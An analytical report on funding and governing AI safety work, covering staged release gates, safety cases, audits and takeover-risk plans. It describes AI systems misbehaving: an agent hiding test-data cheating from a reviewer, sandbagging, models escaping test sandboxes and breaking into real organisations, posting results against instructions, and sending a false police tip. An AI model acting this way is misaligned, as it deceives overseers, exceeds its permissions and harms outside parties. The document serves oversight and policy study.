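In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The result was important because it showed developers that a narrow fault in training data can make a model behave badly in general.

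Qureshi's account of a 2026 interview with Evans describes a subtler flaw in a model that nobody had deliberately trained to behave badly. Claude gave lower odds of the AI investment bubble bursting when the user mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. Evans's work also suggests that training a model to behave well in one narrow area may improve its behaviour in others, just as narrow training in bad behaviour can worsen it.

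A model that researchers have made deceptive may differ from one that becomes deceptive during ordinary training, so a detector that catches the first could miss the second. The laboratory version can also be dangerous. Salon's essay mentions an AI for designing non-toxic chemicals that quickly produced recipes for nerve gas and 40,000 other lethal compounds when researchers reversed its goal in 2022.

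The danger of this research depends largely on how capable the model is. GPT-4o was too weak to do much damage with its hostile opinions, but a frontier model trained to seek power might do a great deal. A programme should study each failure in the weakest model that shows it, and use a stronger one only for questions it can't answer by studying the weaker one. Most of what Hammond wanted from his red tier could begin this way, at lower cost and risk.

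### Letting AI do the research

If AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI, safety researchers will need similar help to keep up. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested whether AI agents could provide it. The researchers gave each agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, one known failure to mitigate, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

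Each agent searched the literature, proposed a remedy and trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single H200 chip. It then improved the remedy over many rounds, using the model's scores on safety tests. The rules forbade copying good behaviour from a stronger model, so any gain had to come from the method. Starting the agents with ideas written by people did not improve their results.

At commercial prices, half an hour on one chip costs a few dollars at most, so a programme could afford thousands of these experiments. But the method works only on failures that people already understand well enough to score, and a concealed plan to seize power isn't one of them. The paper also describes cheating, in which an agent used the test data in its method and hid this from the automated reviewer that had to approve the method.

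Cheating of this kind points to a circular problem. People can rely on an AI's alignment research only if they know that the AI isn't misleading them, which is what the research is supposed to establish. A misaligned AI might plant a flaw in the next model's training, or it might "sandbag" by deliberately doing its safety work slightly badly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic report titled "Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag". Even an honest AI could make mistakes that nobody is expert enough to notice.

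One way around the problem is to ask the AI only for work that people can check without trusting it. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, has tried this with mathematical proof. Its *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) describes a programme in which an AI has to prove that a system will stay within stated limits, and a much simpler program checks the proof. The proof is only as reliable as the mathematical description of the world it uses. ARIA brought forward its work on practical applications after outsiders said it needed to understand users' needs early.

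Another method is to use AI to help people judge the work of other AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan, which includes this method. The plan also uses monitoring and limits on access as a second defence in case the model is misaligned anyway.

A second checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose AI researchers submit 1,000 results, of which 20 are sabotaged, and a checker misses one in five of those, so four get through. A second checker with the same miss rate would leave fewer than one on average if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, but all four if it missed the same ones. Two copies of one model probably do miss the same things, so a programme should use models from different developers, or people, and insert some deliberate errors to see how many the checkers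 catch.

The most ambitious idea is to build AI that deserves people's trust and then hand the research over to it. A participant in the discussion of *The checklist*, an essay on what success in AI safety would involve, noted that such systems could run very fast and do long research projects without anyone checking each step. The participant found it frightening to go from AI slightly better than the best people to AI vastly better in only a few years, and wanted to gain time first. People would still have to decide when the AI deserves their trust, and their evidence would come from a period when it was supervised and may have behaved well for that reason.

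For now, automated researchers are most useful on problems where people can check an answer more easily than they could find it. These include much of alignment work, but probably not the final judgement that a superintelligence is safe.

### Isolated facilities and the failures of 2026

Hammond's plan for dangerous models requires a sealed laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that some of their laboratories had not been sealed.

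OpenAI's agents got out of the test environment through one of its shared services, which had its own internet connection. In late May, one team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related fault in early July did not understand how serious this was. Engineers rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed. OpenAI had monitors that could have raised the alarm, but did not run them on these tests.

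The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but they did not have to escape the test environment, because a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided it, had left a connection open. The earliest break-ins happened in April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed them.

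The oldest of Anthropic's three models continued its attack after identifying the target as real, while the newest stopped. The company warns against inferring a trend from three cases.

OpenAI tightened its controls and paused some training in August, but on 20 September another of its models reached the internet. In a search exercise meant to be offline, the model found a gap in the network restrictions and asked a public chatbot for help. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, an automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. In its safety case for the run, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models and did not let them use tools.

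Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October under a new rule. Its frontier models now train without live internet access and practise on a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had also set AI agents to attack its defences, and that they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the July incident showed why the company should not rely on sandboxes alone.

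These failures support much of Hammond's case. Companies were already doing what he would have called red-tier work in environments they wrongly believed were sealed. A true air gap would have prevented all of these break-ins, because each used a network connection. But none of the facilities had an air gap, so the events of 2026 do not show how well one works or what it would cost.

Cutting data centres off from the internet would probably be a heavy burden. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said it would in effect mean moving research teams into the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the benefits would justify the burden for one company acting alone, which is an argument for a common rule or a shared government site.

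OpenAI said that even its partial measures in August brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Safety researchers need the same computers, so the company gave their work priority when it moved projects to the secured environments.

An air gap would not have helped staff understand what they saw in May, and it might have made the mistake harder to discover. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own security alert led it to the agents. A sealed government laboratory would have no outside company to notice that something is wrong, so it needs monitors on every test and inspectors from outside. It should also test whether weaker models can break out before anyone trains a dangerous one there.

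### Public money and company money

There is no agreed total for government spending on AI safety research, but two British commitments give an idea of the scale. The government started its AI safety taskforce in 2023 with £100 million, and ARIA set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI. These total about $200 million over several years, which is what Hammond thought GPT-4 might have cost to train. The American AI industry spends as much on hardware in under eight hours, at the rate Berg and Ho's projection implied.

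The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because companies fund safety research too and use some of that hardware for it. Many useful experiments are also cheap, as the half-hour training runs show. A government could achieve a lot with a few billion dollars if it funded work that companies neglect, such as building models that are easier to understand and independently checking safety results.

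Salon's essay suggests three ways to spend the money: a single isolated facility, large grants to groups of university laboratories, or prizes, perhaps including $1 billion for a complete solution to alignment. The grants look like the best start because they don't require a new building or an agreed test of success, and they would train more researchers.

The op-ed in the Las Vegas Review-Journal proposes pursuing several ambitious lines of research at once. This is especially useful for alignment because one method can expose another's mistakes. For example, if a model passes every behavioural test but its internal activity looks like deception, researchers know they have more work to do.

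### Results that should change the plan

OpenAI changed course over a safety result soon after the September failure. GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often pressed on without asking the user's permission. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI scrapped the release but hoped to train later models from the same base.

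In July the company had also suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks, after staff saw kinds of failure that its tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Both decisions were sound, but a programme would do better to settle its responses in advance, before anyone has a launch date to defend. It could start with these:

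| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| A more capable model deceives people or exceeds its permissions more often than the last one | Stop increasing capability until researchers can explain why |
| Staff find serious failures that the tests missed | Stop counting those tests as evidence of safety, and replace them |
| A model's written reasoning no longer matches its actions | Stop relying on monitors that read it |
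| An AI researcher hides a step or underperforms on purpose | Have people or unrelated models recheck everything it worked on |
| A model gets out of a facility that engineers had already repaired | Train no more deliberately dangerous models there |
| The same flaws come back in model after model, whatever the remedy | Stop building stronger models and make the case for a wider halt |

The programme could also relax some of its restrictions if misbehaviour kept falling over several generations of models, even in surprise tests by outsiders.

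Small changes in how often a model misbehaves will cause the most argument. Suppose that one model misbehaves in 4 out of 1,000 test runs and its successor in 7. The difference could easily be due to chance. If the figures were 40 and 70 out of 10,000, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Before testing the new model, the programme should therefore decide how many runs it needs, or its managers will be tempted to stop as soon as the results look favourable.

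## Releasing AI in stages

Once a programme has settled which test results would change its plans, it has to decide when people must wait for them. Under staged deployment, a model has to pass a check, called a gate, before more people can use it or before it gets more freedom to act. Gates apply to a single model from plan to product, whereas Hammond's tiers sort research projects by danger. A model that is eventually released for anyone to download passes six gates.

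| Gate | What to test | Who decides in the United States | Evidence needed | Can the step be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The previous model and the training facility | The company | A safety case for the run | Yes |
| During training | Partly trained versions of the model | The company | Abilities below the agreed thresholds, and monitors that work | Mostly, if the model has not reached outside computers |
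| Use inside the laboratory | Behaviour on long, real tasks | The company | A safety case that covers the access staff will give it | Partly. The code it wrote remains |
| Trusted outside users | Dangerous skills, and the users' own security | The company, with voluntary government review | Defenders can use the model before attackers have one like it | Partly. Users keep what they learned |
| General release | Safeguards, under attack by skilled testers | The company, though officials have intervened | Outsiders fail to get seriously dangerous help | Partly. The company can switch the model off |
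| Release of weights | The model with its safeguards removed | The company | It adds little to what people can already do | No |

Steps that are harder to undo should require stronger evidence. In practice, companies have often been strictest about general release, because that is when customers and journalists are watching.

### Thresholds and safety cases

One way to decide when to hold back a model is to set capability thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two. The company may not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", the company also needs safeguards during development, whatever its plans for release. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends what to do, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. According to OpenAI's *Updating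 our Preparedness Framework*, the group works from one document on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work.

Even a Critical model can reach customers. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking skills. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within two months. Its *Safety Systems*, an index of OpenAI's research, lists a safety overview that covers those skills and the stronger safeguards. The Critical threshold therefore required protection rather than banning release, and its value depends on how good the protection is.

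Thresholds can also be too vague to trigger anything. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* said in 2025 that Anthropic had not specified which abilities would put a model in its next safety level, although the company expected to reach that level within two years. xAI had named the tests it would use but not the scores at which it would act. The paper also recommends that staff be required to report abilities well below the level that stops work. For example, if a programme would stop when a model completes half of a set of simulated attacks, staff might have to report a model that completes a fifth.

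A safety case shifts the burden of proof. Work stops until somebody can show that it is safe to go on, whereas with thresholds alone it continues until a test finds a problem. To support the claim that "this model will not break into outside computers during training", the developer could argue that the model lacks the skill, that it has no route out, that it would not try, or that staff would stop it in time. Each argument needs its own evidence, and a reviewer should challenge the assumptions first. OpenAI's safety case for its September training run failed on an assumption about internet access.

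The model escaped in that run eight days before OpenAI published its first guidelines on the subject. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". This modest wording is justified because aircraft engineers know much more about how a wing fails than anyone knows about how a new model will fail.

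### How often to test

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes that staff report on a regular schedule, perhaps quarterly, and also whenever a model shows an ability on a fixed list or effective compute has grown by a set amount. The compute trigger comes from company frameworks. The paper reported in September 2025 that OpenAI tested at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold rise and Google DeepMind at every sixfold rise. Companies revise these frameworks, so an official should check the current intervals before copying one.

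If compute rises a hundredfold, a developer that tests at every doubling checks the model six times, the last at 64 times the starting compute. One that tests at every fourfold rise checks it three times, at 4, 16 and 64 times. One that tests at every sixfold rise checks it twice, at 6 and 36 times.

The table shows when each schedule would catch a dangerous ability, assuming that the tests work perfectly:

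| The ability appears at | Testing at every doubling finds it at | Every fourfold rise | Every sixfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the starting compute | 8 times | 16 times | 6 times |
| 17 times | 32 times | 64 times | 36 times |
| 40 times | 64 times | 64 times | Not within the hundredfold rise |

With a long interval, a test sometimes happens to fall at the right time, as in the first row. In the last row, a long interval lets a developer finish the whole expansion without noticing. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, to take an illustrative figure, the tests would come about every 3.6, 7 and 9 months. A quarterly report would come sooner than any of them, which is a good reason to have both.

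Effective compute also doesn't measure changes to a finished model. New tools or permissions can make the same weights far more dangerous, so adding them should also trigger a test.

The more serious objection is that tests may miss an ability altogether. A model may detect that it is being tested and underperform, or the testers may lack the skill to draw the ability out. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. This problem has no complete solution, but programmes can allow for it by setting thresholds low, giving outside experts more time to test, and requiring the safety case for a model near the threshold to rest on more than the model's apparent inability.

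### Before and during training

Before training starts there is no new model to test, so the evidence has to come from earlier models and from the facility where the new one will be trained. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained smaller models and checked its safeguards on them, Help Net Security reported. This is a sensible way to run the first gate, because the delay causes the company no irreversible loss.

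OpenAI's September guidelines describe what it thinks a developer should have in place. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists these among them:

- Staff and AI agents clean the training tasks, so that a model earns no reward for cheating.
- Developers track how often the model realises that it is in a test, and set a level at which work must stop.
- The automatic graders never see the model's written reasoning, since a model that gets marks for its reasoning may learn to hide things there.
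- Partly trained versions of the model attack the sandbox, to find gaps before the finished model does.
- Records of what agents did go into storage that nobody can alter.
- A monitor pauses the run by itself and alerts a person on call.

These cover reinforcement learning only. They do not deal with what happens when employees start using the model, or when customers do.

Speed matters during training because an agent can do a lot in an hour. Since August, OpenAI has aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the concern is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and should pause the work if they can't. By November, OpenAI also had a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That control would have been useful in September, but it helps only after somebody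 decides to use it, so an official should measure the whole delay, from the first suspicious act to the last.

### Use inside the laboratory

Critics of staged deployment point out that a model can do harm before any outsider has access to it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* bases this argument on two OpenAI disclosures from July 2026. One was about the attack on Hugging Face. The other was about an unreleased model that ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on a public site. Steven Adler compared such incidents to a new aircraft crashing during a test flight and killing people on the ground.

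The objection is right about any scheme that begins at release, and more cases have appeared since. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by the co-founder of a security company, counts roughly 30 disclosures of unauthorised actions during training or testing between July and October, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. About half affected somebody outside the company. But this is a reason to add more stages, with checks before release. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

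The review before internal use deserves more attention than it usually gets, because employees may connect the model to the wider internet and to the company's messages and code. The model may also write part of its successor's training software, which gives it a chance to sabotage the work. Transformer reports that Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June.

It isn't clear who could withdraw a model once it is in use. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026) describes a gap that researchers from Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI found in the published safety frameworks of three developers. One named role can put a model into temporary use before an audit has finished, but no role on public record has the job of withdrawing it. Somebody inside may well have that power, but a government programme should still name the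 person so that a worried engineer knows whom to call.

### Trusted users and the Mythos release

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to match the model before long. Through an effort called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software first. Willison (2026), an independent developer with no model of his own to promote, thought the restriction sounded necessary in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*.

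Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious or critical flaws by 22 May. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in a previous version. Mythos also helped one bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

Fixing the flaws went much more slowly, at least in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Mythos rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as serious. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those and agreed that about 62% were serious, so perhaps 3,900 of the 6,202 were. Anthropic had reported 530 to the maintainers, who had fixed 75, about 2% of the likely total. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because Mythos was finding flaws faster than they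 could fix them.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier found it odd that almost nothing had been fixed and objected that Anthropic released too little detail for others to check. Withholding detail is partly justified because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, but by convention finders give maintainers only 90 days before publishing. About five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger and could not reconcile its entries with the 421 repairs the company claimed. Many repairs never get a public notice, which might explain the difference. There is strong evidence that Mythos finds flaws, since partners and outside firms confirmed it, but it is much less certain how much safer the world's software became during the head start.

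Restricted access also favours a few organisations. The partners Ball names in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* include JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft, which already have enough security staff, while a small hospital that runs its own software had to wait. The European Commission reached an agreement on access only around the start of June, almost eight weeks after the launch, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

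There is a decent case for starting with large companies, since one repair by Microsoft protects millions of people outside Glasswing. IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings* reported that Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in June. The unfairness would be easier to accept if developers published how they choose partners, kept places for volunteer maintainers and set a date to either widen access or explain why not. But each new partner also gives intruders another way in, as Anthropic's contractor did in April.

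### Government review before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that lets the government take part in staged releases if developers agree. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", not before public release, as many accounts say. The review could therefore take place before something like Glasswing begins. The government may also help to choose those partners.

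The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Thirty days is enough to run prepared tests but not to investigate unexpected results. The order also covers only hacking, so a model would not qualify for being able to help design a pathogen or for deceiving its developers. It cannot be read as creating a compulsory licence. Some developers had already agreed in May to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) see models before release, according to EY, so for them the order mostly formalised what they were doing.

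In September a coalition complained that the review framework itself was secret and asked the president to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The request seems plainly right, because nobody can judge a review without knowing its rules. Officials still have to keep the test questions secret, or developers will train on them.

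Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan while working in the White House, opposes going further and creating a licensing agency. He thinks that AI's risks are too varied for one body to handle and that both the industry and its enemies would put pressure on it. He would rather have private organisations verify developers' safety claims. That could bring in more expertise, but a private verifier can't stop a release by itself, so somebody with legal authority would still have to act on its findings.

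### General release and the Fable order

On 9 June, a week after the June order, Anthropic opened the fifth gate by releasing one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Eighteen days earlier, Anthropic had written that nobody, itself included, had safeguards good enough for a general release of such a model.

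Anthropic changed its mind because of the work done on its safeguards. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on them. Its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private firms had also spent thousands of hours trying to break them. Classifiers checked each conversation and blocked dangerous requests about hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past the limit they enforced would still be far from anything useful for hacking.

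The export control order that took both models off the market came three days after the launch. It covered all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of export controls of this kind in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*.

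The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same flaws when given the same work, and that every model the company tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also leads to more refusals of ordinary programming requests. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. Four days later the commerce secretary wrote that the models no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

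On this evidence, the order was an overreaction. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but the government can easily check its claim about weaker models, and the government's letter to the company gave no details of its concern. The episode does show that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from hundreds of millions of people within hours, though they keep the answers they already have. Although the order was meant as a security measure, it also took Mythos 5 away from defenders for two weeks.

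Officials had tested the safeguards before the launch and still ended up in a dispute, apparently because nobody had agreed what sort of finding would justify a recall. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It has since begun to draft, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. The scale has four questions:

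1. How much more can the user do than with tools that are already available?
2. How many kinds of attack does the technique help with?
3. How much work does it take to turn the result into a real attack?
4. How easily could somebody else find the technique?

The Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first question. A single technique that unlocked most of a model's hacking skills would score high on the first two, and would be a good reason to switch the model off the same day. A programme could write such a rule before a launch and let officials order a partial restriction, so that they don't have to choose between doing nothing and cutting off every user.

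### Release of weights

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the same access a thief would get by stealing them. Some users will remove the safeguards, so testers should do the same before release, and the safety case for releasing the weights can't depend on classifiers or monitoring. It has to show that the model without safeguards adds little to what people can already do, or that defenders have had an equally capable model for long enough to prepare. It makes sense to release the weights last, after many people have used the hosted version for months and the developer has seen what they tried.

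Release doesn't require a federal permit, so the developer decides. That leads to the objection that open models will catch up and make the earlier gates pointless. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model from a family whose weights anyone can download, found the same flaws as Fable 5 in the Amazon case. Those flaws were easy to find, so this doesn't show that Kimi K2.7 is as capable as Mythos. But Anthropic expects many companies to have models like Mythos soon, and some of them may publish the weights.

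Releasing AI in stages gives people a limited head start, and its value depends on how they use it. A repaired software flaw stays repaired, so even a few months can be valuable if repairs keep pace, which they did not in the spring. A short delay achieves much less against dangerous biological skills, because a vaccine against a new pathogen takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch. Developers therefore have a stronger reason never to release the weights of models with those skills.

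### The accord and the outside auditors

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers more of the gates than the June order. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to monitor their models during training as well as deployment, and for biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers: the controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is not legally binding, though the president called it morally binding. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the approach as corporate self-policing.

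The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has now promised to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. Auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that the document names no common auditor and no single method of testing, so the six companies could each pass a quite different audit. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint standards body for early 2027, which might narrow the differences.

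OpenAI had already signed up four outside groups in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as linking this to the accord. Apollo's part is the most interesting for safety cases, because it amounts to checking one. Its team of six will spend four months on four claims, which Mowshowitz sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

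1. Training did not reward the model for working against its developers.
2. Determined testers cannot get it to do so.
3. It has not tried to during use inside the company.
4. If it planned to, monitors would detect this in its reasoning.

Each claim could turn out to be false, but if one fails, the others still give some protection. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but Apollo can then explain how the omission affects its conclusions.

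The access is narrower than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who found that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer with a serious complaint would probably keep quiet. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

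### Signs that a gate has become a formality

The most worrying release gate is one that never delays a release. OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that its gate worked at least once, and is more convincing than any description of its committees. But the decision came less than a month after GPT-6 Astra, so the company still had a good recent model to sell. A harder test will come when a developer is behind its rivals and has nothing else to launch.

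Auditors can look at the order of events to check whether the evidence came before the decision. If marketing staff booked the launch before the reviewers had finished, or managers raised a threshold in the same month that a model reached it, the decision probably came first. Auditors can also count how many models received "temporary" permission for use before their audit. One exception may be reasonable, but the audit is a formality if most models enter the laboratory that way.

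Slow discovery is also a bad sign, because a developer that learns late what its models have done has weak grounds for predicting what the next one will do. TechRadar reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police and that nobody noticed for 72 days, and that OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about a breach there.

In early 2027, the first test of the accord will be what companies let the auditors see, and the second will be whether any company changed a training run or a launch because of the auditors' findings. Companies could meet every deadline on the December list without giving auditors much access or changing their plans.

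## Buying time for safety work

A developer that stops at a safety checkpoint while its rivals continue loses some of its lead, so someone has to decide how much of that lead to give up for safety. When its models become dangerous, the front-runner could slow down or stop, and put its people and chips to work on safety until its rivals get close. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to be about two years ahead so that it would have time to do this.

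### Greenblatt's plans

The time available depends on who is willing to slow down. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt ranked the possibilities by the political will they require. He put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes an effort.

Greenblatt is also one of the six authors of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario of July 2026 that uses the same letters a little differently. Its authors measure time by the length of the "takeoff", which runs from AI that can automate programming to AI that could seize power. The estimates in the table's last two columns come from one of them, Eli Lifland, as reported by Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*

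| Plan | Greenblatt's version | Time for safety work | Version in *AI 2040* | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries cooperate closely | About 10 years | The US and China agree on a verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | The US sabotages China's AI projects to widen its lead | 2 to 3 years | 50% |
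| C+ | No equivalent | – | American regulation slows the companies down | About 1.5 years | 45% |
| C | The leading company spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months | The same | About 1.1 years | 40% |
| D | A small team does what it can inside a company that will not slow down | Hardly any | Companies race, with at least 1% of resources for safety | About 1 year | 25% |
| S | No equivalent | – | Frontier development halts for at least a few years | No estimate | No estimate |

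A government-led programme could fit Greenblatt's Plan B without attacking anyone if its lead came from better security and export controls. In *AI 2040*, such a programme would be closer to Plan C+.

Under Plan C the takeoff lasts about a month longer than under Plan D, and the chance of avoiding a takeover is 15 percentage points higher. Plan C+ lengthens the takeoff by about five more months but raises that chance by only five more points. One extra month can hardly explain the 15-point rise. Plan C also assumes a company that takes safety seriously and funds it, and on Lifland's numbers this matters more than the first few months of delay.

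Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, and his co-authors disagree widely. Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover under Plan C at about 20%, while Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo put it at about 70%. But all five authors who gave odds agreed that Plan D is the most likely path if nobody intervenes, putting its probability at 25% to 50%.

Plan S, the proposal to halt development, has no score. In a discussion of the scenario, one of its authors at the AI Futures Project called Plan S a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A. The team still prefers Plan A because it expects a shutdown agreement to collapse within a decade or so. By then, researchers would have made less progress on alignment than under Plan A because they would have had only older models to study. Anyone who expects such an agreement to last longer has good reason to prefer a halt.

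### When to stop

The leading AI company may be unable to stop development if it waits too long, but stopping too early means using its months of lead to study models that are not yet dangerous. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises what Greenblatt and Larsen would advise a responsible company with a lead of one to 12 months.

The company would keep training stronger models until they were capable enough to take over AI research and safety research, whether or not anyone could trust them yet. It would then pause training, because at that point AI can help most with safety work and researchers can study the kind of system they are worried about. Once researchers had good evidence that the models were trustworthy, the company would let the models manage the development of their successors. It would keep part of its lead for this stage, because careful AIs would need time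 too.

The company should stop earlier if it can no longer control its models, or if its lead is large enough to allow two pauses. Poor security also changes the timing, because if China advances mainly by copying American models and methods, an American slowdown slows China too and gives up almost none of the lead. The leading company could then move at the speed China could manage without copying.

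The plan specifies fairly clearly when to slow down, which Aschenbrenner left open. But it takes the company right up to the dangerous point, which the company could miss if a model underperforms in tests. Greenblatt and Larsen consider a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome. They recommend the plan only for a leader with too little time to do better, and they expect real companies to behave less sensibly.

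A more basic objection is that a company needs a lead before it can use one for safety work. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* advised an imaginary developer called Magma to increase its AI's capabilities "aggressively" until AI was speeding up AI software research perhaps threefold. A careful company may gain useful months if it alone follows this advice, but no company gets ahead if they all speed up. When a developer says it is racing now so that it can slow down later, officials should ask how large its lead is today.

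### What nine months would buy

Suppose the leading company is nine months ahead and pauses development for six, leaving it a three-month lead. If AI makes safety research five times as fast, the company can do 30 months' worth of research during the pause, or 12 months' worth if AI only doubles the speed. If a rival steals the model's weights on the first day, the lead is nearly gone, and the company may have to choose between abandoning the pause and being overtaken.

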